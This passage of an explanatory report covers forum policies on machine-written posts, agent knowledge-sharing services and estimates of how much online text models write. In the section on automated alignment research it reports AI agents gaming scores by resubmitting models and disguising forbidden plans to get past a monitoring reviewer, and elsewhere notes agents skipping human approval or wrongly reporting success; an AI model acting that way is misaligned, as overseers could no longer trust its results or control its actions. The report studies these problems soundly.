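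The ban on borrowed language raised a smaller problem. One user asked about a hypothetical case in which a model says a process in someone's mind has "reached equilibrium" and that person repeats the phrase in a post. Another user called the rule unworkable because anyone who talks to models will pick up terms from them. A moderator answered that the rule was about whole phrases, such as the headings that ChatGPT and Claude often write, and that people were welcome to keep useful terms and ideas. "Reached equilibrium" is presumably short enough to be allowed, but nobody said how long a phrase could be.

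The moderators and users didn't settle what to do about drafts written before the rules changed. A user with such drafts said that finding and marking the model's sentences months later would take a lot of time. A moderator replied that the new rules forbade very little that the old ones permitted, so a draft that broke the new rules had probably broken the old ones too. This may be correct about the written rules, but the moderators had just admitted that they hadn't enforced the old ones consistently on established users. The user dropped the argument without giving an example.

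People may also want to quote text that they suspect a model wrote. The moderators recommended putting the quotation in a block or collapsible section to avoid automatic rejection, and labelling it with, for example, the author's name and "suspected LLM usage". This protects the person quoting, but the label publishes an accusation that perhaps nobody has checked.

### Raymond Arnold's dissent

Raymond Arnold, the moderator who worried about implicit vouching, wanted the site to discourage machine-written text more firmly. He thought more than three quarters of LessWrong's users were making a mistake if they gave a model a significant role in their writing. He would mainly trust people to do this if they had written several posts with at least 100 karma, or obviously could, and he thought even they might damage their reasoning in the long run. He accepted methods like Nanda's, which begin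 and end with a lot of human work. He didn't expect votes to solve the problem, because he had seen obviously machine-written posts reach about 20 karma.

Arnold also disagreed with the design of the blocks, which set the model's text in a slightly different typeface between small markers. He wanted them to look more like quotations, so that someone skimming a post wouldn't mistake the model's words for the author's. Habryka wanted curious readers to be able to find out where a passage came from, but he didn't want to remind readers constantly. He feared that obtrusive blocks would discourage authors from using them, and said that anyone could check within five seconds whether a passage was inside one.

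Many readers of the announcement couldn't tell which text was marked as Claude's. Several thought the block ended after one paragraph, and one nearly complained that the moderators had broken their own policy by leaving Claude's text unmarked. Gwern had tried a similar change of typeface for editors' insertions on his own website and often failed to notice it. Someone who followed LessWrong through a feed reader saw no marking. Readers would probably learn the design in time, as Habryka expected, but newcomers and people arriving from a search engine wouldn't have had the practice.

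### The EA Forum's two policies

On 7 May 2026, Toby Tremlett and a colleague announced the EA Forum's first policy on AI writing. They rejected a ban because some writers find models very helpful and some readers don't mind the result. They also rejected relying on karma alone, because readers waste time on posts that look good but contain few ideas. Their "liberal" option required authors to disclose substantial AI writing at the top of the post and had moderators move low-quality posts off the front page. For example, a user who let a model redraft their English could publish the result with a note saying so.

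One user, Austin, objected to putting the note in the first line of an essay, which heَ thought should interest the reader or convey the main point. Tremlett replied on the EA Forum that someone who learned only halfway through that a model had written the text might already have wasted a lot of time. Austin agreed that large amounts of machine-written text deserved a warning in the first sentence, but disliked having to skip notes about copyediting and feedback. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a colour code or a few words such as "LLM usage: minimal", with details available on request.

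Over the next eight weeks, the moderators saw unnecessary disclosures from some people who had used AI only for research or hadn't used it at all. Austin suspected that the default warning box had scared them. The moderators also saw that people who posted low-effort generated text often understated the model's part, opening with a claim that they had substantially edited and endorsed the text.

Labels can stop helping readers if many machine-written posts go unlabelled. Suppose that only half the machine-written posts among the same 200 are labelled, and that these include all 5 good ones because the most careful authors are also the honest ones. A reader who skips the 50 labelled posts misses those 5 and opens the other 150, of which 50 are good. Reading the 150 takes 1,500 minutes, and the good ones are worth 1,500 minutes to the reader, so the gain is zero. With complete labels, the same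 reader would have gained 500 minutes.

On 3 July 2026, the moderators stopped requiring manual disclosure. They had been using Pangram privately to decide whether posts needed a note, and had found it "remarkably accurate". Pangram now scans every post, and the site puts the post in one of four bands: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose bands over exact scores so that they wouldn't depend on Pangram being completely accurate, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. Comments and "quick takes" (short informal posts) aren't labelled, but the moderators appreciate voluntary disclosure.

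Authors can see their label before publishing by saving the post as a draft and waiting a few seconds. This lets honest authors challenge a mistake early, though others can use it to reword a generated post until the label disappears. An author can dispute a label by emailing the moderators or by reporting their own post with an explanation. The July version of the policy was still on the EA Forum (2026) in November.

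These bands are close to what Nanda had asked for on LessWrong, and the LessWrong moderator's objection applies to them. Readers can't tell from "Partly AI-written" whether the model wrote the background section or the sentence about how confident the author is. The bands help readers decide whether to open a post, but readers who want to know which claims are the author's own need labels on individual passages, which are hard to add to mixed text.

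### Who bears the cost of mistakes

Manual disclosure mostly hurt honest people, because careful authors who disclosed a model's help risked losing readers. Those who lied lost nothing unless a moderator intervened. Readers had to read unnecessary disclosure notes and also lost time to posts with false ones.

Automatic labels make lying less useful, but they introduce false positives, which are human-written texts that the detector marks as machine-written. On the EA Forum, a wrongly labelled post stays up for anyone to open and judge, but until a moderator corrects the label, the author loses the readers who skip labelled posts. On LessWrong, the software can reject the post, and then nobody reads it unless the author persuades a moderator. An established author can probably find a moderator to ask, but a newcomer may leave instead, and readers won't know the post existed.

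The two sites have also set their thresholds in opposite directions. LessWrong lowered its threshold, which catches more machine-written text but puts more human authors at risk of being wrongly flagged. The EA Forum's bands let some AI text through unlabelled, so its readers are more likely to mistake it for human writing. A missed post probably does more harm on LessWrong, where the rules give readers reason to treat unmarked text as the author's own testimony.

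LessWrong's approach is defensible only if false positives are very rare. Users occasionally denied having used AI, so Ruby tested the detector to be fair to them and found no false positives in old posts. Even an accurate detector can make mistakes, and the EA Forum's approach is gentler on the author when that happens.

### Labels as a reason to skip

Nanda retracted his complaint that LessWrong's blocks were intrusive after looking at them again, but he still expected to take one to mean a "high probability of slop". Another reader joked that subtle blocks were useful because authors would use them freely and "then I'll know who to ignore". A third mostly skipped the sections written by models.

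One purpose of the label is to let readers skip machine-written posts, which is sensible if most of them are poor. But people whose posts are better than average lose readers too, because their posts carry the same label. Before the March policy, a LessWrong user argued that someone who got good alignment research out of a model would have to do the research and then convince people to read it despite the label. The user suggested a separate category for people with a record of using models well. A moderator replied that models couldn't yet produce such research automatically, and that allowing unmarked text would let in far more bad posts than good ones. The user's worry is no longer hypothetical, because by August 2026 AI agents at Anthropic were beating experienced researchers' ideas on some well-defined alignment problems.

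Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a warning at the top of a post implies that something is wrong with it, so authors might avoid the warning by working in a way that makes the post worse. Tremlett expected this to be rare, but confirmed that he had meant to slightly discourage authors from using AI for the final draft. The EA Forum's first label was therefore meant to deter AI use as well as inform readers. Habryka, by contrast, wanted authors to feel free to include a lot of machine-written text.

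A LessWrong user suggested labelling the human-written passages instead, so that the label would feel less like a punishment. This would suit a site where most text comes from models, but dishonest authors would have a reason to put the label on machine-written text, so the moderators would still need a detector. People on both forums argued about how labels would affect readers but gave no figures on how many skip labelled posts. One LessWrong user reported that some posts made up entirely of marked blocks had received upvotes, so a label doesn't always put readers off.

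### Unverified research by models

Labels on machine-written text also miss posts in which people restate a model's mistakes in their own words. One LessWrong commenter considered it "way more important" to know that a model had done the research than to know that it had written the text, and proposed flagging any fact that a model had produced and nobody had independently checked.

Another commenter cited a LessWrong post about solar storms. Its author had used language models in the research, and the moderators had curated it. One moderator defended the decision and wrote that people had convinced themselves for no good reason that the post was full of major errors. Jeffrey Heninger then reported, after showing the post to an expert, that "the plasma physics in this post is mostly wrong". The moderator tentatively accepted that the post had more errors than he would have wanted and was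 no longer sure about having curated it. He still thought that its main argument was fine and that most of the complaints about using models for research missed the point.

A commenter defended a similar view by arguing that people could already research badly with Google, and that the failure in both cases is that the author didn't check. Someone replied that many authors trust models too much, so the same carelessness now produces more confident errors. The solar storms post can't settle this, because an author working without a model might have made the same mistakes. But it shows that a post can get past the moderators and be recommended to the whole site before anyone with the right expertise reads it.

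LessWrong's 2025 rules prohibited information that the author hadn't verified. The March 2026 rules don't repeat this requirement, and they exempt a person's own text about facts that a model found. The EA Forum strongly recommends that authors check a model's statistics before using them, but doesn't require it. An unchecked figure from a model will therefore usually carry no label on either site if the author puts it in their own sentence.

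## The case for accepting machine-written posts, on the main site or in a place of their own

Some forum users argue that moderators should ignore how a post was written and let readers judge what it says, because a proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, and a bug fix either works on the reader's machine or doesn't. They add that votes already sort good posts from bad, and that suspicion of AI text silences people who have ideas but lack the time or the English to write them up. Others would give AI agents their own site, where nobody expects to hear from a person.

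### Judging a post by what it says

EA Forum users argued about machine-written posts in September 2026, after a daily reader complained that the list of new posts had become exhausting. The reader estimated that 15 to 20 new posts appeared each day, mostly from new accounts and mostly with long, vague titles that took a minute to work out. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but kept opening generated posts that seemed to have no human thought behind them. The reader asked moderators to delete the posts that Pangram flags, or at least to show the flag in the list.

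One commenter asked for examples, and a reader supplied a selection of that day's posts. The commenter objected that the reader had shown only that a model wrote them, not that they lacked merit. After skimming the posts, the commenter thought their subjects were worth discussing. These included the problems of giving AI systems narrow rewards, whether memory could give an AI a self, and directing resources to widows. But a worthwhile subject is weak evidence of a worthwhile post, because a model can write fluently about any subject without adding an idea.

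The same commenter writes slowly and has a job that takes more than 60 hours a week, so they often have to choose between working an idea out with Claude or ChatGPT and not posting it. The complaint had 50 karma, and its popularity made the commenter feel alienated from a community they had belonged to for about six years. They had already held back some posts. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody on the forum sees the posts that people decide not to write.

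The head of the team that runs the EA Forum doubted that a simple rule against AI writing would work, because the site might lose good posts. In one example, two authors dictated their detailed thoughts on animal welfare technology to a model, which turned them into a post that the team's head considered high-quality. Without the model, the post would have taken much longer, and the authors might never have written it. The team's head preferred to move poor posts off the front page case by case.

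Who wrote a post stops mattering once a reader has checked it completely, but few readers do that. In the earlier example, half the human posts and one in twenty machine-written posts were good. Suppose that every good post passes a quick skim, and so does a fifth of the bad ones. A human post that passes is then good 83% of the time (0.5 out of 0.6), and a machine-written post only 21% of the time (0.05 out of 0.24). A reader who has only skimmed both is right to trust the human post more. With a test that no bad post can pass, both figures rise to 100%, and knowing the author adds nothing. Judging by content therefore works well for code that a reader can run, but badly for a long essay about AI consciousness.

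Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong moderator who posts as Raemon, raised a similar concern about how much moderators can keep up with. Models let many people submit text without checking whether it is true and relevant, so he thinks a post has to be "reliably true" rather than true by chance.

Defenders of the EA Forum's open approach answered that voting deals with posts that are hard to assess. One argued that a ban is justified only if a post is worse than nothing, and that a post that is merely hard to assess is not. It will get little karma, so few people will see it. Readers can also check the estimated reading time, the automatic summary, the AI label and the author's record before opening a post. They could also have a model screen new posts, and check its judgement on some borderline cases.

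Reading the posts before voting on them takes a lot of time, though. If five people each spend 10 minutes on every new post, and there are 15 a day, that is twelve and a half hours of reading a day. Volunteers won't do this for long, and one participant wanted stricter rules because newcomers' posts were already being drowned out. Screening by a model would save much of this time if it worked, but a screen that favored good structure and confident prose would let through the posts that waste people's time.

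Another commenter saw value in answering even hopeless posts. LessWrong's moderators had reportedly received many from people experiencing "AI psychosis", whose chatbots had encouraged them to publish far-fetched theories. The commenter argued that someone who never hears what is wrong with a theory stays stuck on it, which is bad for them and for society. This is humane, but the people with the most expertise would have to spend their time on the posts least likely to be worth it, and the author can generate a new version faster than anyone can refute the old one.

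### Making the author answer for the text

A more demanding version of this view accepts a model's help but makes the person who posts the text responsible for it. Gwern's rule is that a person must improve AI text before posting it. They have to make sure that the references exist and support the claims attached to them, that the text makes sense, and that each of the model's edits is an improvement. Comparing the output of several models or adding a critique also counts as improving the text. Gwern reasons that anyone can paste a comment into ChatGPT, so posting the raw reply gives readers nothing they couldn't get themselves. He would treat such comments as spam, with downvotes and bans.

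His rule also says that writing a comment should never take the author much less effort than reading it takes the readers. A ten-word correction that took an hour of checking would meet this requirement, as would a long generated report that somebody had spent a day verifying.

A moderator on the forum for Swift, Apple's programming language, set out a similar standard in the thread *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, after a technical discussion had gone off course. The language's core team was still working on an official policy, which the moderator expected to allow AI help if people took personal responsibility for the result. The moderator saw nothing inherently wrong with such help but named two dangers. People who would feel dishonest making up a convincing claim find it much easier to leave in one that a model made up, so the model may "launder misinformation". A model can also produce text so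 quickly that other participants spend all their time keeping up and eventually drop out, leaving the person with the model in control of the discussion.

The moderator therefore wanted people to review everything a model writes for accuracy and length, and to take special care over claims they might not fully understand. Writing with a model this way would probably never save time if done properly, but it would let people write posts they couldn't have written before and learn something in the process.

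If the moderator is right about the time, the standard does little for the EA Forum commenter with the 60-hour week, who uses a model to save time. It does more for someone who knows the subject well but struggles with English, who can judge the claims and needs help only with the wording. People who use a model to write beyond their knowledge have the most to gain, but they will find the standard hardest to meet because they are the least able to notice when the model is wrong.

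Moderators can't see whether a poster checked a text, so in practice they hold posters responsible by punishing mistakes. This gives regulars with a good reputation a strong reason to be careful, but not people using disposable new accounts. A forum that relies only on holding posters responsible would still need a way to deal with newcomers, who seem to submit most of the EA Forum's machine-written posts.

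### Automated alignment research

On LessWrong, the dispute over stigma had higher stakes, because the posts in question might help make AI systems safe. Early in 2026, one user warned that anyone posting alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as intended) labelled as machine-written would have to do the work and then overcome readers' distrust of the label. The user thought doing the work should be enough, since the people best at getting research out of models might be poor at winning over LessWrong's readers and might not be established figures there.

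The critic suggested giving users with at least 100 karma a kind of credit for using models, which they would lose if they repeatedly posted rubbish. Another idea was to charge a fee in karma. The critic also thought the site had room to experiment, since moderators had rejected about 12 posts by hand for AI writing in six months, while the site had accepted 507 posts in February alone. But software had made the great majority of the rejections, so a looser rule might let in many more than those 12 posts.

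A moderator replied that the site already allowed people to use models for research, and that models had surely done much of the work behind a recent LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The moderator doubted that models could yet do alignment research by themselves, and was certain that they couldn't do it so cheaply that the cost of having an expert check and write up the result would matter. If they ever could, the moderator argued, more than 80% of it would come from AI companies first, and everyone would have to rethink far more than a forum's rules.

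Within months, automated researchers had done some of this work. In an earlier 2026 study, Anthropic had nine Claude agents look for better ways to train a model without access to the correct labels. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, they closed 97% of the gap between the starting point and a model trained on the correct labels. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) then tested the approach on ten familiar problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and complying with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards.

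For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper. A monitoring model checked the code for rule-breaking, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, sent it to a separate program for scoring and posted the result to a shared forum. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

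On each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that behaved well in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards would score 0.5. The researchers used three to five tests for each problem and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that scored zero on any test scored zero overall. They also excluded methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

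The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top-scoring methods also improved the models on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

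The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 scored attempts. With that many attempts, a team can beat a single proposal even if its typical idea is no better. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The researchers also started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, which makes it harder to argue that the agents needed an expert to choose it for them.

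The moderator's point about cost also holds up less well now for this kind of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, not counting the graphics processors. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so an expert would cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day of checking and writing up the result. Human work is now more than half the combined cost, so it would help if a model could do the writing too.

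The work came out of Anthropic, so the moderator was right that AI companies would get there early. But the team has published its code, and the outsider the critic had in mind, an academic with access to a suitable graphics processor, could run something similar. LessWrong's rules would not require a label if the academic wrote the paper themselves. If a model wrote it, the academic would have to mark the text, but readers could run the code and see the scores without relying on the prose, so the second hurdle is fairly low for results like these.

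It is much higher for work that no test can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The research would look convincing, and people would wrongly believe they had made a system safe. Arguments about whether a future model might hide its goals are work of this kind, as are many LessWrong essays. Chen and colleagues cite the same problem as a limit on their own results.

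The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, even with tests and a monitor in place. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in some of the others it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a method that the researchers reported. But the researchers found the cheating by having a model scan the agents' full record of work, including their written reasoning, while forum moderators see only the finished post.

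### A site for coding agents

The forum that Chen and colleagues gave their agents seems to have helped. When they removed it from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they tried this only once. Nobody had to read the agents' posts for pleasure or judge whether they were sincere. The agents needed to know what had worked, and they could see that on a leaderboard.

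Several organisations have tried to build public places where agents can post. Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for agents, grew quickly, and Meta soon bought it. *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*, a 2026 letter in a newsletter, describes the agents' conversations about their "souls" as mildly entertaining and calls for something more practical, like Stack Overflow.

Stack Overflow bans machine-written answers on its main site, but in June 2026 it launched Stack Overflow for Agents to collect them. The company reasons that agents waste time and money solving problems that other agents have already solved, because what one learns is usually lost when its session ends.

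Suppose a programmer's agent can't connect to a database because the makers of a software library changed it last week, after the agent's model was trained. The process then goes as follows:

1. The agent searches Stack Overflow for Agents before experimenting. If it finds a fix, it tries it.
2. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. A "TIL" (short for "today I learned") records what broke, what the agent tried, and why the fix worked. A "Question" describes a problem that remains unsolved. A "Blueprint" sets out a design that other people's agents can reuse.
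3. The agent shows the draft to the person it works for, who decides whether to publish it.
4. Other agents that try the fix report whether it worked as written, worked with changes or failed. These reports, along with votes and replies, appear with the original post.

Agents earn reputation on the new service by checking others' posts rather than by posting. This is sensible because an agent can produce any number of plausible fixes, but evidence that one of them works is scarce. Searching also takes an agent little effort, so a large number of mediocre posts does less harm than it would to human readers, as long as the search puts tested posts first.

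Human approval may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that publication requires human approval, but Stack Overflow's announcement describes an instruction file that tells the agent to show its draft to a person, and an agent can fail to follow instructions. A busy programmer may also approve a draft without reading it. Stack Overflow warns that one bad Blueprint could mislead every agent that builds the same kind of system.

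Stack Overflow tries to discourage carelessness by making people register their agents through their own accounts and tying each agent's record to its owner's reputation. How well this works depends on how much reputation the owner has to lose. The announcement's sample profile shows an agent called JonnyFive, registered by the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, whose reputation of 101 was below the network's usual threshold for downvoting.

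The reports on whether a fix worked can also be wrong. *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (2026), a blog post by a developer who uses coding agents daily, points out that agents can wrongly believe they have succeeded, whereas a company that runs its own agents can check the results of automated software tests. Several reports help only if their errors are independent. If an agent mistakes a failed fix for a success one time in five, three independent agents will all do so less than 1% of the time. If all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. This is Benson-Tilsen's problem of Carol and Bob, who both got their opinion from Eve. Stack Overflow could reduce it by showing which model each report came from and asking agents to attach their test results.

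### How people received it, and how much agents use it

Stack Overflow's regular users disliked the company's platform for AI agents. According to *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, the announcement on the site's own discussion forum had a score of −48 in June, and all twelve answers were critical. In the most popular answer, with 70 upvotes, a user asked how the company would make money from visitors that don't look at advertisements. In another, a user pointed out that the company's terms of service banned AI agents from using the platform. Users also objected that the new posts lacked the Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse answers from the main site. On Hacker News, the launch drew only 17 points and six comments.

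Most of these objections concern the company, which had already angered its volunteers with a deal to license data to OpenAI. They don't show that the service fails to help agents. The blogger considered the problem real and described watching Claude Code spend 15 minutes on an outdated way of connecting to a database. But somebody had posted the solution on GitHub three weeks earlier, so the agent had failed to find information that was already public. Another place to store it would help only if agents search there more reliably.

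There is little public evidence of how much agents use the service. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reported in October that people were registering agents at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plugin. The report gave no absolute numbers, and a registered agent may never post. In a statement of 29 October, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company still called the service a beta.

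Alex Lato, Stack Overflow's vice president of product, said in TechStrong TV's *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents* that agents might soon outnumber human contributors. According to the notes to a December interview with her, PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, agents use TILs and Blueprints more than questions and answers. If so, agents mostly use the site to leave notes for one another, and the question-and-answer format that made Stack Overflow successful with people may matter less to them.

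### Mozilla.ai's cq exchange

Mozilla.ai has built a similar service with much tighter control over what becomes public. In March 2026, it introduced cq, an open-source system for storing what agents learn. At first, people had to store this information on their own machines or servers. With *cq exchange*, Mozilla.ai stores it for them in a private area that their agents can reach from anywhere. An agent proposes a "knowledge unit", and the agent's owner accepts or rejects it on a website. Agents and command-line users can do almost everything else, but only the website offers this review.

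Any agent can also search a public collection for free, but at launch only Mozilla.ai's staff could add to it. This restriction protects the collection from careless or malicious posts, but it also means that a fix found by an outside programmer's agent stays private, however useful it would be to others. Mozilla.ai accepts that a shared collection can't stay relevant if only its own employees add to it, and is working on a way for outsiders to nominate entries. It will then need people or software to review the nominations, and will face the same shortage of reviewers as the forums.

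The number of GitHub stars for cq rose from 2 to more than 1,100 between its introduction and the launch of the exchange. Stars show that programmers are interested, but they don't measure how often an agent found a working fix there.

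## How many posts are machine-written?

People who want machine-written posts removed from their forum often say there are very many, while people who oppose removal say there are a few bad ones that anyone can skip. Both can be right about the same site, because moderators, people who open every new post and people who only look at the front page see different posts.

A figure such as "10% of posts are machine-written" means little unless you know whether it measures posts submitted, published or read. Suppose people submit 200 posts to a forum, and models wrote 100 of them. The moderators reject 80 of the machine-written posts and publish the other 20 along with all 100 human posts. Machine-written posts are then 50% of submissions but about 17% of published posts. If each human post gets 50 readers and each machine-written post gets 10, only about 4% of what people read is machine-written.

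### The web as a whole

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement and covers web pages of every kind. It used Open Pangram, a freely available version of the Pangram detector, to check 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that a model had written or substantially edited them.

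Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, the share was over a third, or 35% according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. That share is consistent with the figure for all pages if roughly a quarter of them are new and those include nearly all the machine-written ones. This calculation is rough because many pages have no date.

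The higher figure is the better comparison for a forum's new posts, and the lower one for its archive. If a site with a million human-written answers adds 10,000 more, half of them machine-written, then half of what a daily reader of new answers sees is machine-written, while a visitor sent to a random answer by a search engine has about a 0.5% chance of seeing a machine-written one. Stack Overflow has a large archive from before 2022, so its daily readers could see a much higher share of machine-written text than its visitors from search engines.

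The detector makes some mistakes. Pew Research Center, which ran the study, reported in its notes on the method that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have written them. The commercial version, Pangram 3.3, flagged very few of the same pages. An error of one percentage point hardly changes the 35%, but it matters where the rate is low. In early 2026 the detector flagged about 1% of pages on .edu sites, up from about 0.5% before ChatGPT, so perhaps half of the 2026 figure is error.

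In the same period, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages. LessWrong is a .com and the EA Forum is a .org, but it would be a mistake to apply those rates to them because shops and advertising pages have little in common with a forum where people argue under persistent names. Bestvater and colleagues also counted every page once, regardless of how many people visited it.

### Reddit

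The data on Reddit is better than the data on the other forums, though most of it covers the whole site and not just its programming communities. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) analysed posts and comments written between January 2022 and December 2024 in 51 large subreddits (forums within Reddit). They began with 38 million comments and kept the 9 million that had at least 250 tokens, or very roughly 190 words, because detectors do better on longer texts. They counted a comment as machine-written only if their detector put the probability at 99% or higher.

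The researchers describe machine-written text as marginal on Reddit overall. The highest monthly shares among comments were 8.5% on r/teenagers in February 2023, and 7.7% on a men's fashion forum and 6.3% on r/askscience, both in July 2023. On r/politics the share never passed 1.3%. The researchers suggest that people go to discussion forums to express their own views and to question-and-answer forums to get useful replies, which a model can easily generate. If so, Stack Overflow would attract more machine-written text than LessWrong, all else equal.

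The strict threshold probably misses a lot of machine-written text, and the filter leaves out three quarters of the comments. But the result for r/teenagers may be too high. La Cava and colleagues report high rates there throughout the period and conclude that teenagers took up the technology early. Their data start eleven months before ChatGPT's release, so if the rate was already high then, the detector was probably mistaking some teenagers' writing for a model's.

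Pangram, which makes the detector, published more recent figures in July 2026. Its browser extension scans posts as people scroll past them, and some users agreed to share the results. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reported that, among the Reddit posts of over 250 words that these users saw, about one in ten was machine-written. The Decoder reproduced the company's table, which gives the share as 13% for these posts and 3% for Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words.

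According to PPC Land, the sample contained 1,002,627 posts from five platforms, more than a third of them from Reddit. Pangram estimated that 4.4% of all the Reddit text was machine-written. The share was this low because 72% of the items were replies, and people had written 98.1% of those. Among posts that start a discussion, the share was 11.6%. These posts tend to be longer than replies, but they were still 5.25 times as likely to be machine-written after Pangram controlled for length.

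Moderation may partly explain this. Pangram credits Reddit with removing accounts that post large numbers of generated replies, so people may have submitted many more such replies than the extension's users saw.

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install a detector are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but people might also install one because they read sites with a lot of AI text, which would push the figures up. Pangram also profits when people worry about the problem. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the figures are too high or too low without comparing its users with ordinary readers.

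The data also don't measure what people read. Pangram counted each post once, so a post that a thousand users scrolled past has the same weight as one that a single user saw. Among the longer posts that users saw, 41% on LinkedIn and 10% on Substack were machine-written. Because rates differ this much between platforms, nobody can work out the rate on Hacker News or the EA Forum from the rate on Reddit.

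### Hacker News

For *How much of HN is AI?*, the security researcher Michal Zalewski, who blogs as lcamtuf, examined the top five stories on the Hacker News front page for each day of February 2026, 140 in total. He noted which ones were about AI and used Pangram to find those that a model had probably written.

Stories that were about AI, written by AI or both made up about 40% of February's total. The machine-written share can't have been higher than that and was probably far lower, because so many stories were about AI. These took four of the five places on 4 and 12 February and arguably all five on the 5th. In a later count, the combined share had risen to roughly 60% in the first half of a month and about 50% by its end, but news about AI could explain the whole increase.

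Zalewski read every story that Pangram flagged and agreed with the results. He thought the detector had, if anything, missed a couple. This is some support for the detector, but he already knew which stories it had flagged, and people find signs of AI more easily when they expect them. In the Hacker News discussion of his post, one reader said Pangram had rated some of their own AI-generated articles 100% human. The reader had supplied the structure and the main idea, and thought this was why nobody could tell. If many people write this way, the detector undercounts machine-written posts.

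We would learn little about Hacker News users even if we knew exactly what share of the forum's top stories were machine-written. Most top stories are articles on other websites, so their authors may never have visited the forum, and its ban on generated text applies only to comments.

The top five also differs from submissions as a whole. beekthos, in *Show HN*, found the word "AI" in 14.4% of all submission titles in 2026, up from 10.9% in 2025. Adding terms such as "LLM" and the names of models raised the 2026 figure to 21.9%. Several commenters pointed out that these figures measure topics, and a person can write about AI without using it. Still, the figures are well below the share in Zalewski's top five. Some of the gap could arise because titles miss some stories about AI and his total includes machine-written stories on other subjects, but voters may also favour the topic. If votes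 can change the mix of topics this much, they could also raise or lower the machine-written share.

Since late 2022, submissions to Show HN, the page for users' own projects, have risen from 805 to 4,199 a month, while submissions to the whole site have grown by a factor of only 1.3. Models have made software quicker to build, which probably explains much of the increase, but people may still have written the posts about it themselves.

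For comments, the best evidence is Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (2026). Marginalia suspected bots after noticing many banal or oddly off-topic comments and some gibberish, and compared about 700 comments from Hacker News's feed of recent comments with about 700 from its feed for newly registered accounts. Em dashes, arrows and similar symbols appeared in 17.47% of the new accounts' comments, against 1.83% of the others. The new accounts also mentioned AI more often, in 18.67% of comments against 11.8%.

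Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large, though the comments may come from far fewer than 700 accounts, and one busy bot could have written dozens of them. The harder problem is getting from symbols to authorship. Plenty of people type em dashes, and plenty of machine-written comments contain none. If *m* is the machine-written share of the new accounts' comments, *r* is the share of machine-written comments with such symbols, and *h* is the share of newcomers' human comments with them, then

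*mr* + (1 − *m*)*h* = 17.47%

Marginalia measured only the total on the right. The answer for *m* depends heavily on what one assumes about the other two:

| Machine-written comments with symbols (*r*) | Newcomers' human comments with symbols (*h*) | Machine-written share (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.83% | 16% |
| 50% | 1.83% | 32% |
| 100% | 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 19% |

The first two rows assume that human newcomers use these symbols exactly as often as established users, but they may not. A newcomer might be announcing a product in polished marketing prose, or using a model to correct their English. People may also be picking up the style from what they read. Bestvater and colleagues found that on web pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from about 6 to 11 per 10,000 words between 2023 and 2026, though machine-written pages could account for most of the increase.

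One commenter on frontpage offered to bet that 95% of new accounts were bots. Marginalia's data are compatible even with that figure if only about 18% of the bots' comments contained the symbols. That share would be strangely low for text in the models' usual style, but anyone can tell a model to avoid dashes. Marginalia's finding is good evidence that new accounts post more machine-written comments than established ones, but it gives little indication of how many.

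A figure for the whole site is even harder to get, because it depends on how much the new accounts post. If they write one comment in twenty and 16% of those are machine-written, they add 0.8 percentage points to the site's total. Any machine-written comments from established accounts would add to that, but the comparison can't detect them because it uses those accounts as the baseline.

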